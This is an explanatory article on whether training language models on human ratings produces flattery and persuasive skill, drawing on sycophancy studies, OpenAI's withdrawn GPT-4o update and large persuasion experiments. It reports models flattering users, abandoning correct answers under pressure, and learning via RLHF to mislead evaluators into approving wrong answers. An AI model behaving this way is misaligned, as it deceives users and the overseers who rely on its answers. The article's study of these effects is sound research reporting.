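# Does training AI for momentary approval produce skill at changing people's beliefs?

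## What is the difference between winning approval and changing a belief?

A large language model writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly by having people judge the replies and adjusting the model until its replies earn better judgements. Users and researchers have complained that this produces flattery. In experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants, conversations with a model have often changed what people think about politics or conspiracy theories. People disagree about whether training for approval helps to explain this persuasive effect. A model trained extensively to please people may also have acquired some ability to persuade those who disagree with it. Or pleasing and persuading may be separate skills, and a model may improve at persuasion only when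 its training draws on what people believe afterwards.

### How a model learns from ratings

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in human writing. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, put the amount of text at hundreds of billions of words or more. All later training is called post-training. Developers often start it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and then use approval signals, which are people's immediate judgements of replies, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies.

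In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot answers the same question twice and a rater picks the answer she prefers. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the preference model, to predict them by giving each reply a score. If two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means that about 73% of raters should choose the higher-scoring reply. The developers then have the chatbot answer many new questions, score its answers with the preference model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. They use the preference model because human raters could never read that much text.

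In this kind of training, no one asks the rater what she thinks about the subject of the conversation, either before she reads the reply or a week later. Changing her mind earns a reward only if it also makes her prefer the reply. Agreeing with her is an easier way to earn the same reward. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported that people are more likely to prefer a reply when it matches the user's views. Sycophancy means that a model puts approval ahead of accuracy or candour, whether by agreeing, praising or withholding criticism.

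### How researchers measure a change of belief

Measuring a belief takes more work than collecting a rating. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 adults in the UK how far they agreed with statements about a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of them then talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to argue for one side, and answered the same questions again. A control group answered the questions without having a persuasive conversation.

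Suppose the issue is a new tax on sugary drinks. People who talk to the model average 30 before the conversation and 42 after it, a rise of 12 points. People in the control group also start at 30 but finish at 33, perhaps because answering questions about the tax made them think about it. That 3-point rise would have happened without the model, so subtracting it from the 12 leaves an effect of 9 percentage points.

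Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the same effect slightly more directly. They compare only the two groups' final views, here 42 against 33, because random assignment gives both groups the same starting point on average. They then adjust for any chance differences in starting views. If the control group had started at 31 and finished at 34, the raw gap in final views would be 8, and the adjustment would add back up to one point, depending on how closely people's final views follow their first ones. This detail is easy to miss. Stafford's newsletter post *Language models are persuasive* first described the outcome as each person's before-and-after difference. He corrected it after a reader noticed the mistake and Ben Tappin, one of the study's lead authors, explained the calculation.

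By this measure, the average conversation in the study moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side. The score doesn't show how the model persuaded them, since a sound argument and an invented statistic can produce the same shift. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which works through open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The scale also measures what people say they think, which Stafford warns may not translate strongly into what they do.

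A developer could train directly on this number. Hackenburg and colleagues did so for some of their models, using 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicts belief change. An ordinary preference model instead predicts which reply people like. The two are built in much the same way, but the human participants are asked different questions.

### One conversation, four possible outcomes

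Suppose a shopkeeper who opposes a drinks tax rates her support for it at 25 out of 100. She asks a chatbot about the tax. It calls her worry about lost sales shrewd and explains what the tax might cost a small shop. She is pleased and taps the thumbs-up icon, but if a researcher asked again, she would still rate her support at 25. An approval signal captures only her thumbs-up, not whether her view changed.

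Besides pleasing her, the same reply might move her from 25 to 15, or leave her at 25 but make her certain where she had been wavering. This is reinforcement, in which a person becomes surer or more extreme in a view she already held. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which agreeable models reinforced people's attitudes and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Reinforcement is a real change in belief, so it counts as persuasion under a loose definition. But if a flattering model moves opponents of the tax from 25 to 15 and an equal number of supporters from 75 to 85, the mean stays at 50, and an experimenter who looks only at the mean will conclude that nothing happened.

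Now suppose the chatbot argues for the tax. It gives her figures on diabetes and on how shops fared where similar taxes came in, and she moves from 25 to 40. She still opposes the tax on balance, but less strongly. This is persuasion against resistance, the outcome that matters most for the dispute about approval training, because agreeing with her could not have produced it. She may not have enjoyed the conversation, and might well have given the reply that called her shrewd a higher rating. The 9.4-point average in the UK study includes both people like her and people who already leaned the model's way. Participants who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points on average, although they also had more room to move.

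The shopkeeper may not keep her new view. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the shopkeeper's 15-point shift faded at that rate, she would end up at about 31. Other effects seem to have lasted longer. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, a 2025 essay by Ethan Mollick, cites a study in which three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction was still there three months later. Users give a thumbs-up before anyone can tell whether a change in belief will last, which is one reason to doubt that ratings alone could teach a model lasting persuasion.

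Approval and belief can change together, in opposite directions, or independently, so an experiment has to measure them separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this for everyday tasks by comparing users' ratings of an assistant with changes in their opinions, their confidence and the quality of what they write with its help.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers also distinguish a model's capability, what it can do when asked, from its propensity, what it tends to do unasked. To test capability, a researcher tells the chatbot to make the best case for the drinks tax and measures how much the shopkeeper's opinion changes. To test propensity, the researcher lets the shopkeeper ask for help with her accounts and watches whether the chatbot starts to argue for the tax.

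The UK study measured capability, since its models had instructions to persuade. In June, the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) described later experiments that suggest how strong that capability has become. Across 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, AI systems out-persuaded expert humans, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The experts matched the AI systems only when the researchers placed artificial limits on the AI.

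We can't tell from these results which part of training was responsible. Jones and Bergen list three ways a model can come to behave persuasively: its pre-training text contained examples of persuasion, its developers rewarded persuasion during fine-tuning, or its prompt instructs it to persuade. All three may apply to a commercial chatbot. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than an ability, so approval training could make a model better at arguing and also less inclined to contradict anyone. A chatbot that always sides with a user may still be able to change the user's mind when instructed to.

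### Three claims about approval training

*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the strong claim that training a model for approval is enough by itself to make it persuasive. It argues that testers reward answers that convince them, whether or not the answers are good. As models improve, testers find the answers harder to check and more often mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Training then reinforces whatever they chose, and, in the post's words, "The answers that get chosen are necessarily the more persuasive ones." The author admits they haven't thought of anything else the training could be selecting for, and invites suggestions.

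Mollick's essay gives an example of winning approval without changing a belief. On LM Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of competing models, a user asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145. The user preferred a long, flattering reply full of emojis, whose riddle made no sense, to a duller reply whose riddle worked. The winning reply was more fun to receive and didn't need to persuade the user of anything. Approval training therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to change beliefs, though part of the claim is better supported. When a rater has to decide whether an answer is right, a model that talks her into accepting a wrong one has changed a belief, if a narrow one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators approved wrong answers more often after a model had this kind of training. The strong claim also requires transfer,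 a gain in one skill caused by training on another. A rater checking an answer to a hard question usually has no stake in it, whereas the shopkeeper has a position, reasons for it and a shop to lose. If the strong claim holds, a model told to argue for the tax should change the views of people like her noticeably more after approval training than before it.

The middle claim is that approval training builds general skills useful for persuasion, such as reading what a person wants or sounding warm and clear, but may not make a persuader on its own. Jones and Bergen come close to this view. They point out that developers have trained models to elicit particular psychological reactions from users. They argue that this training, together with what models absorb from human writing, makes it plausible that models are powerful persuaders "or could be trained to be". Most of the mechanisms they list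 have little to do with ratings, including exposure to persuasive text, knowing more facts than any one person, and some skill at inferring other people's mental states. Ratings are relevant mainly to reinforcement learning, which they describe as a way for developers to reward persuasion directly.

Mollick's view is also near the middle. He argues that AI systems can persuade without a personality because they already have an "innate ability" to fit arguments to the individual. Tuning for approval adds a likeable character, and he expects the combination to be powerful. Social psychologists call this second element ingratiation, which means making oneself liked through praise, agreement or favours. To demonstrate the combination, Mollick built Vendy, a chatbot that plays a vending machine and tries to sell lemonade to people who want water. Vendy is friendly, but Mollick instructed it to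 sell lemonade, so it doesn't show that friendliness sells more. He also cites an unpublished experiment on Reddit in which bots posing as people with invented life stories proved very persuasive, but his essay doesn't compare them with bots that made the same arguments without the life stories. The middle claim allows for a modest gain in persuasiveness from approval training at first, and a larger one if developers later train the model on belief change.

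Sceptics, mostly in informal online discussion, claim that approval training teaches a model only to please. They argue that current models learn about people from text and from preference models, which is enough to predict what people will say or like. But the models get almost no practice at trying to change a person's views and seeing whether they shift, and good data of that kind would be expensive to collect. On this view, approval training might leave a model no better at changing the shopkeeper's mind, or even worse at it, because the model has learned to give way when she objects.

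Stafford does not discuss approval training, but his reading of the experiments supports the sceptic. He concludes that models persuade through ordinary evidence and argument, that the psychological techniques the researchers tried mattered less, and that tailoring messages to individuals added little. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, practice at being agreeable is unlikely to produce the skill. The sceptic can also accept that AI now persuades better than experts, since the knowledge behind that result could come from pre-training.

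The sceptical claim has its own weakness, because it assumes that models learn to please from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, through each stage of training, and reports that sycophancy seems to arise mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Companies rarely publish their training in that much detail, so it is hard to know whether the same is true of the chatbots most people use.

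## What does training on people's ratings reward?

Even if most sycophancy arises before a model is trained on people's ratings, that training could still add to it, or could mostly teach something else, such as clear writing. Which it does depends on which replies people choose and how training on those choices changes the model.

### From choices to scores

Developers fit a preference model to a large set of raters' past choices. For each choice, the model gets a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the rater picked. Suppose it scores a reply that calls the shopkeeper's worry shrewd one point above a reply that argues with her, which means the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater picks the flattering one. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks that reply and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. Developers adjust the model to make the average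 penalty over all the choices as low as they can.

Bradley and Terry published the formula for these predicted chances in 1952. It uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change no prediction. A score therefore predicts only how a reply would fare against its rivals, and doesn't measure truth or usefulness. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what this single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the layout of the page where she chose. Agreement affects the score the same way, by appearing more often in the replies that people pick.

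Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might favour replies that agree with the user. A rater may prefer a reply that feels supportive or saves the user's face, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the belief and pick the reply that matches her own opinion. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the same person writes the message and judges the replies, as when someone using a commercial chatbot clicks thumbs-up. A company that hires raters can instead give them messages other people wrote.

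### How a slight preference grows in training

Developers want the chatbot to give high-scoring replies while staying close to what it was before. In the idealised version of this training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the best compromise is to multiply each reply's original probability by e^(β·r), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly the training favours high scores, and then rescale the results so they add up to one.

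In an invented example, people send the chatbot a mistaken claim, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 62% of the time. The fitted gap is then about half a point. If the chatbot agreed with such claims 40% of the time before training, it will agree 52% of the time with β at 1, 64% with β at 2 and 83% with β at 4. A modest preference among raters can therefore make agreement the chatbot's usual behaviour. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, training with β at 2 would cut agreement to 20%. With the original preference and β at 2, a chatbot that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time, because this kind of training can only reweight replies the model already gives.

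Counting wins isn't always enough to predict whether training will make a chatbot agree more or less often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something plainly dangerous and loses 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons, but the dangerous replies score so low that they pull the average score for agreeing below the average for correcting. Very light training would therefore make the chatbot agree slightly less. Under stronger training, with β at 1, the dangerous replies nearly disappear and agreement rises from 40% to 47%.

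Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly released preference models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and rarer on the rest. Training on the same preference model would therefore teach a chatbot to correct people on most of these questions and to give in on a large minority. These questions all have right answers, which gives raters a reason to reward correction. On a question without one, such as whether to tax sugary drinks, raters may have less reason to prefer a reply that disagrees with the user.

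### The early evidence that raters favour agreement

A 2023 Anthropic study led by Mrinank Sharma tested five chatbots: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When the researchers asked for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, all five praised a passage more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. In a second test, the researchers responded to the chatbots' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4, which had the lowest rate, on 42%. In a third, a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which cut accuracy by up to 27%. In the last, users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the chatbots often repeated the error although they could name the right poet when asked.

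All of these chatbots had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although not always the strongest. Its effect was small, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage.

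The researchers then built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared truthful corrections with a sycophantic reply selected from thousands of attempts to be as convincing as possible. Claude 2's preference model rated the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher rating to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to pick the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

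These crowdworkers had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else, so a wish to have their own message praised can't explain their choices. Some may have already believed the misconception, but how well the reply was argued must have been at least part of what persuaded them. Ratings can therefore reward convincing writing as well as agreement, and a model could write convincingly without agreeing with the user.

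Optimizing replies against Claude 2's preference model gave mixed results. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced both the repetition of mistakes and the adoption of users' wrong answers. Sycophancy was also present at the start of reinforcement learning, which fits the later finding that earlier training stages account for much of it.

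### What else wins a comparison

More recent work has found the lean toward agreement smaller than many people assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human choices: Anthropic's data, in which crowdworkers play the part of users; votes by real users on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena; and Community Alignment. In the first two, preferred replies were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in the third there was almost no difference. Preferred replies often did agree more when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

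The paper concludes that it is too strong to say models learn to flatter because people like flattery, and proposes a narrower explanation. If most claims in the data are true, raters have good reason to reward agreement, but a model may learn only that agreement is rewarded. This fits the arithmetic above, where a small gap in scores becomes a large change in behaviour. It would also mean that a company can't remove the problem just by finding raters who dislike flattery.

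Presentation matters as well. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook on RLHF, Lambert compares two answers to the same question, one from a model trained only to imitate examples and one from a version then trained on preferences. The second is longer and has numbered points and bold headings, but gives much the same information. He suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site that compares chatbots, and finds that the associations of formatting, length and language with winning overlap a good deal. Long answers often have headings and lists too, so it is hard to tell how much any one feature contributes.

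Length seems to matter more to raters on contested subjects, where persuasion is most at issue. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that the rating gain associated with longer replies was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, while the gain associated with relevance to the question was 1.43 points smaller. These are associations, and they leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model that wrote a reply and the reply's position on the page accounted for 19.5% of the variation within a conversation, and adding all the measured text features raised this to only 25.6%. Some of the remainder could be quality of argument, which such features capture poorly.

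### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI was already training ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. For an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

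OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. It believed they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed just the thumbs data, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about ratings.

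Before OpenAI released the new version, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test at that stage measured sycophancy. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on those results. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well in them.

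OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might well reduce flattery if people tire of it, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. The shopkeeper could enjoy talking to a chatbot for a year, and so score high on long-term satisfaction, without changing her mind about anything.

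### Agreeing with a view and praising a person

The GPT-4o update showed that a model can please people in ways that have little to do with agreeing with their opinions. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for many of these behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table shows how many papers covered each type, and one paper can cover several.

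| What the model defers to or flatters | Openly | Through tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or value | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Most research has looked at open agreement, especially with factual mistakes. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another, because the first measured whether models give in to factual objections and the second measured how they handle requests for personal advice. They also surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts mostly agreed that deferring to a user's position counts as sycophancy, but they were divided about subtler ways of pleasing the user, such as softening criticism.

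A chatbot that agrees with the shopkeeper that the tax is a bad idea gives up any chance of changing her view, but one that praises her head for business can still argue for the tax. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that agreement and praise are separate inside models, and that researchers can increase or reduce either one without changing the other. If ratings mostly reward praise and warmth, training on them need not make a model agree with everyone.

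Ratings of whole conversations don't separate the two either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions. On one benchmark where 50% would be neutral, the model with no special instructions sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

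People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Making the model more sycophantic than usual didn't raise those scores further. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the model did it. Higher ratings also didn't correspond to more changes of opinion. People changed their answers in 36.1% of discussions with the objective version and 37.7% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 198 other people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions of the model.

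### How approval training could weaken one side of persuasion and strengthen the other

A small model makes it easier to see how these findings could fit together. The formulas and numbers are an illustration and not a finding, and no experiment has estimated them. Let q stand for the quality of a reply's expression and argument, and d for the distance, on the 100-point opinion scale, between the position the reply takes and the user's own view. Suppose that

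rating = q − c·d

belief change = s·q·d

where c is how much people dislike being contradicted and s is how readily they change their minds. A well-made reply earns a higher rating, and a reply that contradicts the user earns a lower one. To move someone, a reply has to be good and has to take a different position, so a reply that agrees completely moves nobody, however good it is.

If c is 0.05, a reply with a quality of 6 that takes a position 40 points from the shopkeeper's earns a rating of 4, while a reply with a quality of 5 that agrees with her earns 5. If ratings work like a preference model's scores, the weaker reply wins about 73% of the time. Among replies at the same distance, the better one gets the higher rating. Training on these ratings therefore pushes d toward zero and also raises q.

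Now suppose that, before this training, the chatbot's replies have a quality of 5 and sit 10 points from the user's view when it has no instruction to persuade. Training lifts quality to 7 and removes the distance. An instruction to argue for the tax fixes the distance at 40 points both before and after. With s at 0.02, the formula gives these results:

| | Quality | Belief change with no instruction | Belief change when told to persuade |
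|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval training | 5 | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
| After approval training | 7 | 0 points | 5.6 points |

Approval training can therefore make a model less inclined to persuade but more capable of it. After this training, a chatbot would appear harmless if tested only in ordinary use, but more dangerous if tested only when instructed to persuade.

Whether propensity falls depends on how far the distance shrinks. Contradicting people doesn't always lower ratings, as the factual questions showed, and on those questions training would push a model toward correcting people. If the distance shrank only from 10 points to 8 while quality rose to 7, the uninstructed chatbot would move people by 1.12 points, slightly more than before. In this example, propensity falls only if the distance drops below about 7.1 points.

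As long as belief change is proportional to quality, a 40% rise in quality produces a 40% rise in belief change at any given distance. This holds even if belief change doesn't rise steadily with distance, since people may well dismiss a position very far from their own. But the gain does depend on the chatbot holding its position. If approval training has also taught it to give ground when the shopkeeper objects, the distance will shrink during the conversation. Once it falls below about 28.6 points, the trained chatbot persuades less than the untrained one did at 40. Chatbots do retreat under pressure. When Naveed and Fain had simulated users repeatedly press for a wrong answer, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini finished with the right answer on only 59.6% of questions. The version instructed to be objective finished at 81.9%, so a firm enough instruction to persuade might also keep a model from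 yielding.

The most doubtful assumption is that q is a single quality, so that whatever raters reward also changes minds. If training mainly adds headings, length and warmth, while beliefs respond to evidence and argument, q should be two numbers, one for presentation and one for argument. Training could then raise presentation by two points, leave argument unchanged, and produce the same 4.0-point belief change. The result also requires the skill gained in writing agreeable replies to carry over to hostile conversations. It may not, because the chatbot gets less and less practice at arguing against its users as training brings it closer to their views. OpenAI gave each major update of GPT-4o new post-training, so one way to check is to compare how well different versions persuade people under the same instruction.

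## Are models trained on approval better at persuading?

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well two versions of GPT-4o persuaded people. With the same instructions to persuade, the newer version moved people about three points further on a 100-point scale. Something OpenAI did between the two releases made the model more persuasive, but it's much harder to say whether training on approval signals was responsible.

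### How the 2025 study worked

The study consisted of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 individuals. The researchers took ten political positions from YouGov polls for the first round of conversations and compiled 697 more for later rounds, in areas such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The control group chatted with a model about unrelated subjects, such as dogs or phones.

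The 19 models fell into two groups. The researchers post-trained most of the openly available models themselves. These came from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and each was fine-tuned on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so they differ mainly in size and pre-training. The other group, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, came with whatever post-training their developers had given them.

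Among the models with identical post-training, those pre-trained with ten times as much computing moved people 1.83 points further on average. Among the developer-trained models, the gain was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of a 1.18-point loss to a 1.85-point gain. For example, GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computing to pre-train as GPT-4o, but the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive.

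The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Telling stories worked no better than the plain instruction. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked slightly worse, and so did deep canvassing, in which the model first asks about the participant's views. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

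### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI released the older version on 6 August 2024 and the newer one on 27 March 2025. Outside researchers believe the two are the same size. In the third experiment, the August version moved people's views by 8.62 points and the March version by 11.76.

Hackenburg and colleagues usually give the gap as 3.50 points, but that figure includes conversations in which a reward model trained on belief change chose the replies. Without the reward model, the gap between the two versions was 3.15 points. The smaller figure better reflects OpenAI's training because it leaves out the researchers' own efforts to make the models persuasive. It is still large, since the researchers estimate that a model would need about a hundred times as much computing in pre-training to gain that much persuasiveness.

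The March version's claims were also less accurate. The share rated accurate in fact-checking was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. The table below covers all four models in the third experiment and separates conversations in which the model was told to use facts and evidence from those with the other seven instructions. These figures include conversations that used the reward model.

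| Model | Claims per conversation, other instructions | Effect in points, other instructions | Claims per conversation, facts instruction | Effect in points, facts instruction | Accurate claims, facts instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 72% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 45% |

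The March version made about three times as many claims as the August version, regardless of its instructions. The researchers use this difference to explain why the March version was more persuasive.

### How much the number of claims explains

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Despite the name, it isn't adjusted for length, so a model that writes twice as much with the same number of claims per word scores twice as high. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the claims, and it found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. To check its counts, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their counts correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87).

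Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Under the seven instructions other than the facts instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made 6.5 more claims than the older version. At that rate, the extra claims would add about 1.9 points, and the actual gap was 3.3. Under the facts instruction, the March version made 17 more claims, which would add about 5.1 points, and the actual gap was 5.0. The number of claims could therefore account for more than half of the newer version's advantage in the first case and all of it in the second. This is only a rough check, because the rate comes from comparing instructions, and the effect of each claim may differ between models.

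The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested, and 75% between those with developer-trained models. A condition is a particular combination of model, instruction, extra training and personalisation. They got these figures by comparing how well they could predict people's final views with different amounts of information. In an invented example, people's starting views explain 60% of the variation in their final views, and adding the average shift in each condition raises this to 62%. If adding only the expected number of claims in each condition instead raises it to 60.9%, claims account for 0.9 of the 2 percentage points, or 45%.

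The 75% figure covers differences between instructions as well as between models, and asking for facts has a large effect on the number of claims. The figure is therefore not the share of the gap between the two GPT-4o versions that claims explain. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the claims, and telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone or the structure of its arguments.

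Grok-3 is a clear exception in the table. It made the most claims under both kinds of instruction but was less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o. With the other seven instructions, it made ten more claims per conversation than the August version, which should have made it about three points more persuasive, but the difference was only half a point. Even among the third experiment's randomly assigned instructions, more claims didn't always help. Models told to emphasise that other people already agreed with a position made 12.0 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the plain instruction, and were about 0.9 points less persuasive. The content of the claims must matter too.

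Having more to say about the subject seems to matter more than having a longer conversation. In the third experiment, conversations under the deep canvassing instruction had the most messages on average and changed people's views the least.

False claims could also explain why the less accurate version persuaded better, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The proportion of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. This was a fairly weak test because the instruction changed accuracy so little. Across the other conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They concluded that the falling accuracy was more likely a by-product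 of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

### What happened when AI had to write at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined the role of information more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports the experiments in which AI beat experts who had prepared for hours. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly paired each participant with an AI system or a human persuader, who argued for one of ten UK policy positions in a text conversation. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers told the AI models to provide information, because that strategy had worked best in 2025.

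The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 of the most successful contestants in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
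|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the human persuaders in these two experiments was reliably better than the average AI conversation. The AI's lead was larger with participants who started out less favourable to the position, although they had more room to move towards it. Among people who had opposed it, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

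In later experiments, the AI also changed more minds than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and was more than three times as effective at raising money for Save the Children. A participant can move a slider to please an experimenter, but is less likely to give away real money for that reason. The donations therefore show that AI persuasion can affect what people do, though someone who gives to a children's charity may not have changed her mind about anything.

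In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They saw which of their past conversations had changed someone's view, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the likely range ran from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5, so the rise could easily be chance.

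That result is only weak evidence against the claims explanation. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which would add about half a point at the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim. An experiment of this size couldn't reliably detect such a small change.

In the first experiment, human debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. In the second, the researchers also tested an AI with instructions to keep its messages to the debaters' typical length, and they delayed its replies to match the debaters' typical speed. Its messages averaged 51 words.

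The unrestricted AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI's estimated lead was 0.0, with a likely range of about 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI's advantage didn't come from keeping people talking, since its conversations lasted 6.5 turns and the restricted AI's lasted 6.4. But the unrestricted AI delivered roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation, compared with about 330 for the restricted AI.

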